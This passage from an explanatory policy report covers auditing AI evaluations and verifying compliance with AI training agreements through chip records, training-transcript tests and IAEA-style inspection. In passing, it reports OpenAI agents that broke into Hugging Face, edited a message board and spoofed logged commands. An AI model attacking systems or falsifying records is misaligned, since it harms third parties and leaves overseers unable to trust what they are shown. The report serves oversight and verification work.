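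To check that the log is complete, the auditor needs a record from outside it. The auditor could issue 200 numbered tickets before the test and require one for each run, just as the IAEA could count its swipe kits. The 40 missing runs would then leave 40 unused or unexplained tickets. The auditor could also compare the log with a separate record, as METR did with the message board. If the servers kept their own list of runs, and the auditor picked 10 from it at random, the chance of picking at least one missing run would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

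Neither method catches a test that the developer ran earlier without telling the auditor and then repeated under slightly different conditions. To catch it, the auditor would need to know about everything the company ran, which is similar to the IAEA's problem with undeclared locations.

If OpenAI had stored a hash of each message on a separate, secure computer as the message arrived, METR could have resolved one of its doubts about the Hugging Face records by checking whether agents had edited the message board before 20 July. Hashes would not have helped with the spoofed commands, because the agents falsified those entries as the system was recording them.

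### Pledges and laws

Most of the recent American commitments concern who may look at the evidence, and most are voluntary.

| Rule or pledge | Status | Property it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Complete and independent, if they can search the records themselves |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Independent, though each company works with its own auditor |
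| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Independent, for models that companies submit |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Binding | None directly |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Complete and independent |

Pledges on embedded evaluators first came in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that the evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, added that Anthropic planned to bring in several organisations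 and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

If the companies carry this out, the evaluators could look for records that nobody had selected for them, which METR could not do at OpenAI. They could also watch a test as it happens. But "comparable to employees" is a loose standard, since many employees cannot see everything. The pledge's value will also depend on who chooses the evaluators, how easily the company can remove them, and whether they need permission to publish.

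The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. The accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

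An auditor could do this by checking procedures, without examining the runs behind a published test result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could pass their audits after quite different checks.

The signatories have since agreed on deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but they don't specify what an auditor may examine.

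An executive order in June had already set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to advanced models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as continuous with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Government testers can collect independent evidence about the models they receive, but a company can decline to submit a model.

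State laws are binding but mostly produce self-reports. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York have laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, although New York's takes effect only in January 2027. Published statements are useful because outsiders can compare them with later ones, as they could with Iran's old declarations. Anthropic proposes that federal law also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

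AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register could make it easier to see who audits whom, which would help in judging auditors' independence, but being listed would not by itself give an auditor access to a company's records.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. The fine for incomplete answers is the closest this group comes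 to a rule about completeness, though the Commission still has to discover that something is missing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary actions. Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) answered that even the standards Anthropic sets by example are "woefully inadequate". The disagreement matters less for evidence than for policy, because an auditor has to be able to find out whether a company has met whatever standard a government chooses.

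### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to keep some records private. The Hugging Face transcripts describe working attacks on real companies, and publishing them in full could help other attackers. Records of biological or chemical tests may contain dangerous instructions, and logs can include customers' private data. Giving outsiders employee-level access also adds accounts that a thief could use to steal a model.

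Trade secrets are the other main reason for withholding material. A competitor could learn from a transcript how a company trains its agents, or use the raw reasoning to train a rival model. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from chains of thought in the public report, while METR's private report had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some details of how the main model was trained. Outsiders can't easily assess some of these cuts, including one that removed part of an agent's name.

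Limits on publication do less harm than limits on what evaluators may see. METR's staff read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, so the redactions did not affect their judgement of the evidence. METR's report stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The public has to take METR's word for this, much as IAEA member states rely on inspectors who keep military secrets.

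When access is voluntary, evaluators who press too hard risk losing it. METR acknowledged that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It said this concern had affected judgement calls in the editing, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

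The limit on the model that carried out most of the attack is the hardest to judge. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible precaution for a system that had just broken into another company, but it also prevented METR from repeating the test, which might have been the best way to find out how readily the model would attack again. An encrypted model, unlike a demolished building, can be restored, so OpenAI could still let investigators run it under secure conditions.

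## What an undeclared AI training run leaves behind

METR could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had told it they existed. If governments agreed to limit AI training, inspectors would also have to look for models that nobody had reported. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have proposed ways to verify compliance with one. The main difficulty is that training has no good equivalent of the dust that a uranium workshop sheds whether or not its owner wants it to. The most informative traces of a training run are computer files, which the developer can delete.

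### Files, chips and buildings

During training, computers process a huge amount of data and adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. This leaves logs, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. An inspector with all these files could work out what data the developer used, how much computing the run took and what the model can do. If the files had been deleted, the inspector might recover something from a disk but could not count on it.

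Particles in a centrifuge hall can show the highest enrichment its operators reached, but a chip used to train a dangerous model looks the same as one used only to forecast the weather. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Physical and commercial traces are harder to remove. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building with power and cooling, suppliers and staff. Developers listed 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who worked on an undeclared run might talk, and so might the people who built the data centres. A secret project could employ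 fewer people, though, and AI systems are taking over more of the engineering.

These traces show that somebody had the means to train a large model, but not that they did so, because they could have used the same building to run a chatbot for customers.

### The footprint of a large run

Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose an undeclared run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly get about half the theoretical speed in training, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption:

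days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of top speed × 86,400)

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 145 days

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. A government could hardly hide all of that from satellites, suppliers and foreign intelligence for five months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, identifies cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

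The footprint shrinks in proportion to the run:

| Operations in the run | Chips busy for 145 days | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts |

A site with 10,000 chips would need roughly 10 megawatts in all. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world already had between 335 and 1,325 openly labelled data centres above that size in 2023. A site with 1,000 chips would have to be picked out from a much larger number of ordinary buildings, so the paper predicts that searching for hidden capacity will become intractable as the limit falls. Newer chips also make the search harder, because a run needs fewer of them. If each were three times as fast, the largest run in the table would need only about 33,000 chips.

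If a project spread a training run using 100,000 chips across 100 buildings, each site would look like the last row of the table. Baker and colleagues warn that the growing success of such decentralised training makes satellite images and inspections less useful. But the project would still have to buy 100,000 chips, so sales records, chip tracking and staff willing to talk would remain useful.

Public information about chips is patchy. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The paper estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and even the lower figure would be enough for several runs like the example. Epoch worked from permits, company documents and satellite images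 and concentrated on large, visible sites, so the 15 per cent figure is a poor guide to what governments could find with sales records and intelligence.

### Making the chips keep a record

Because training leaves no dust, Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips record evidence as they work. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the snapshot, and its hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file) would stay on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer would also have to keep a training transcript with the data, settings and regular checkpoints.

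Inspectors would then use a register of chip owners to choose chips at random. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. If a developer had deleted a transcript, the hash would still be on the chip, with no transcript to match it.

When the floor of a building at Parchin went missing, Iran could say that it had renovated, and inspectors had to argue about why. By contrast, if an agreement required AI developers to keep training transcripts, losing one would be a breach whatever the reason, and Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt in itself. Disks fail, so a workable agreement would need some tolerance for accidental losses.

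Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips to catch a large run. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which gives a chip about a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one after a month. Suppose that 100,000 of the world's 20 million chips, or 0.5 per cent, spent the month on a forbidden run, and that every chip kept these records. Inspecting 480 randomly chosen chips would catch the run about nine times in ten:

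1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.95)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 48,000 for the same chance. Snapshots from early in a run would also be weak evidence, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's calculations therefore cover only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

He estimated that finding any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The staffing estimate is encouraging, but it depends on a complete register and reliable chip records.

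Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors could not rule out training runs small enough to fit on these chips. He expected them to matter less as newer chips overtook them. But chipmakers have sold millions more since then, and a later agreement would have to deal with those too.

### Can inspectors trust the transcript?

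A developer could hand over a false transcript, so inspectors need a way to tell whether the data it lists produced the model. Rerunning the training would take as much computing as the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests that need less. The tests rely on an effect that is the closest parallel in training to uranium dust.

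A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Researchers call the size of its prediction errors the loss, so the effect is easy to measure:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

If a model's loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on a passage it has just trained on, its memorisation of the passage is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that this figure was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, and then faded. Inspectors can therefore check whether each checkpoint matches the data that supposedly led to it. They need the intermediate checkpoints because much of the effect has gone by the end of training.

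The method also fixes the starting point. The developer calculates a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character would change both. The researchers argue that nobody could then feasibly find an innocent dataset that seemed to lead to a model trained on something else.

In trials on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published models with up to 1 billion, the tests exposed records that joined two separate runs and records that listed data the developer had not used. The new tests used 1 per cent of the data and would add about 1.3 per cent to the original cost of training, not counting any segments that inspectors chose to rerun.

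Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, because inspectors cannot test whether a model has memorised text they have never seen. In the experiments, additions sometimes showed up as unusually large changes between checkpoints, and rerunning that part of training confirmed them. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss small additions. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its own training data by trial and error, so nobody can fix the data order beforehand. This gap is bigger than it was in 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

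The experiments were also tiny by current standards. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each word fragment processed), the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 76 million times fewer than the example. Encouragingly, memorisation became clearer as the models grew. It is still unclear whether the tests would work at the example's scale against a government trying to cheat.

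### Six ways to check one claim

Baker and colleagues started from what a state would have to prove: that its declared training happened as described and complied with the rules, that its known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work, and that it has no large hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever claim inspectors checked least well, so excellent tests of transcripts would be of little use if nobody were looking for hidden chips.

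They then described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 94 per cent of the time. But layers that all depend on the same government's cooperation could fail together, just as swipes taken from one rebuilt wall can all miss contamination behind it.

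Their report also develops the idea of making deletion visible. Each chip could sign a certificate for every job and keep a count of how many it had signed. If the count is 1,200 and the developer produces 1,150 certificates, 50 are missing. The count would serve the same purpose as the auditor's numbered tickets described earlier, but would also include runs the auditor had never heard about.

Another check resembles nuclear material accounting but tracks computing time instead of uranium. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover 60 million, the owner has to explain the other 12 million, which could be idle time, repairs or an undeclared run.

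Inspectors who did not trust the chips could try to measure their activity from outside, but only imprecisely. Chips may run at anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job. Weather also affects speed, which varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. If the uncertainty came to 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations in a year, an eighth of the example run, and inspectors could not tell the discrepancy from a measurement error.

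### What has been built

The table shows how developed the main proposals were. Most of it follows Baker and colleagues' July 2025 assessment, so some of the engineering may have advanced since then.

| Proposal | Built or tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots saved by chips | Design only | Chips secure enough to trust |
| Tests of training transcripts | Small language models | Reinforcement learning and small additions |
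| Certificates signed by chips | Limited open-source version | Proof that none is missing |
| Devices that sample data between chips | Early research | Suitable hardware and a method of analysis |
| Power sensors | Ordinary meters exist | Turning readings into a count of operations |
| Confidential tests of a model | Pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute | Resistance to hacking by a state |
| Whistleblower programmes | Established in finance | Unclear whether staff would defy a government |

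The confidential tests use a feature of some chips that lets two parties combine secret material without showing it to each other. A developer could supply a model and inspectors could supply their questions, and each side would see only the result. The British pilot involved Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and related security features. These flaws matter a great deal when the inspected party owns the machine and may have help from a national intelligence agency.

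Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and Epoch counts about five times that many frontier chips. Devices fitted outside existing chips would avoid this expense, but a device that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so these devices could keep only samples. Research funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of these devices, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware.

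Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees routinely visit an office the inspectors control, so that a visit would not single anyone out. Such a programme could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks. A government might weaken it by confining undeclared work to a small, closely watched group.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is broader, covering several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. A summary from their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, groups the agreements into five families and stresses that inspection must protect both sides' most important secrets. A method acceptable for traffic statistics may be unacceptable for state secrets. Choi and colleagues left this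 problem to later researchers, because their inspectors had to see the data and the weights.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for a harder task, checking limits on research itself. Some are ways to find covert projects. Research can involve many small experiments, so it may leave a much fainter physical trace than one large training run. The paper ranks the methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but a government could learn little from it about how often each method would work.

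### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Several of these proposals borrow from the IAEA, including cameras, random inspections and checks on building design. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods could offer. The methods transfer to AI better than the kinds of evidence do, because a model differs from uranium in ways that sometimes help inspectors and sometimes leave them with nothing to find.

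A surviving model is better evidence than a particle in that inspectors can keep testing it. Two laboratories can run identical copies and repeat the work ten years later with better methods, but nobody can go back to the rooms at Lavisan-Shian with modern instruments. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely until better analysis is available, which might deter a developer who could pass current tests but not later ones. However, a model survives only if somebody keeps it, whereas the particles at Varamin lasted about 16 years even though crews had demolished most of the plant around them.

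The most serious difference from nuclear material is that a model can be copied. If someone removes 40 kilograms of enriched uranium from a store, an inspector can detect the loss by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Shavit noted that once a developer has trained a model in breach of the rules, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Even if inspectors watched a government delete every copy they knew about, they could not show that it had kept no others. Limits on training therefore have to work before the model exists.

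The amount of computing that inspectors need to look for also falls over time. The IAEA's thresholds for bomb material are based on physics and have stayed useful for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips 145 days to train would need only 6,250 chips for the same period four years later. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They think verification could be used to monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before similar systems spread.

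The supply of chips is easier to watch than the supply of uranium, which occurs in rock all over the world. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make the most advanced chips, and manufacturers can give every chip a permanent serial number. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if governments controlled where all new chips went, they would need to search for hidden computing capacity only once, when the agreement began. That first search would be like asking a state to declare all the uranium it had ever produced. Millions of chips would already be in use, and inspectors would have no sales records for some of them.
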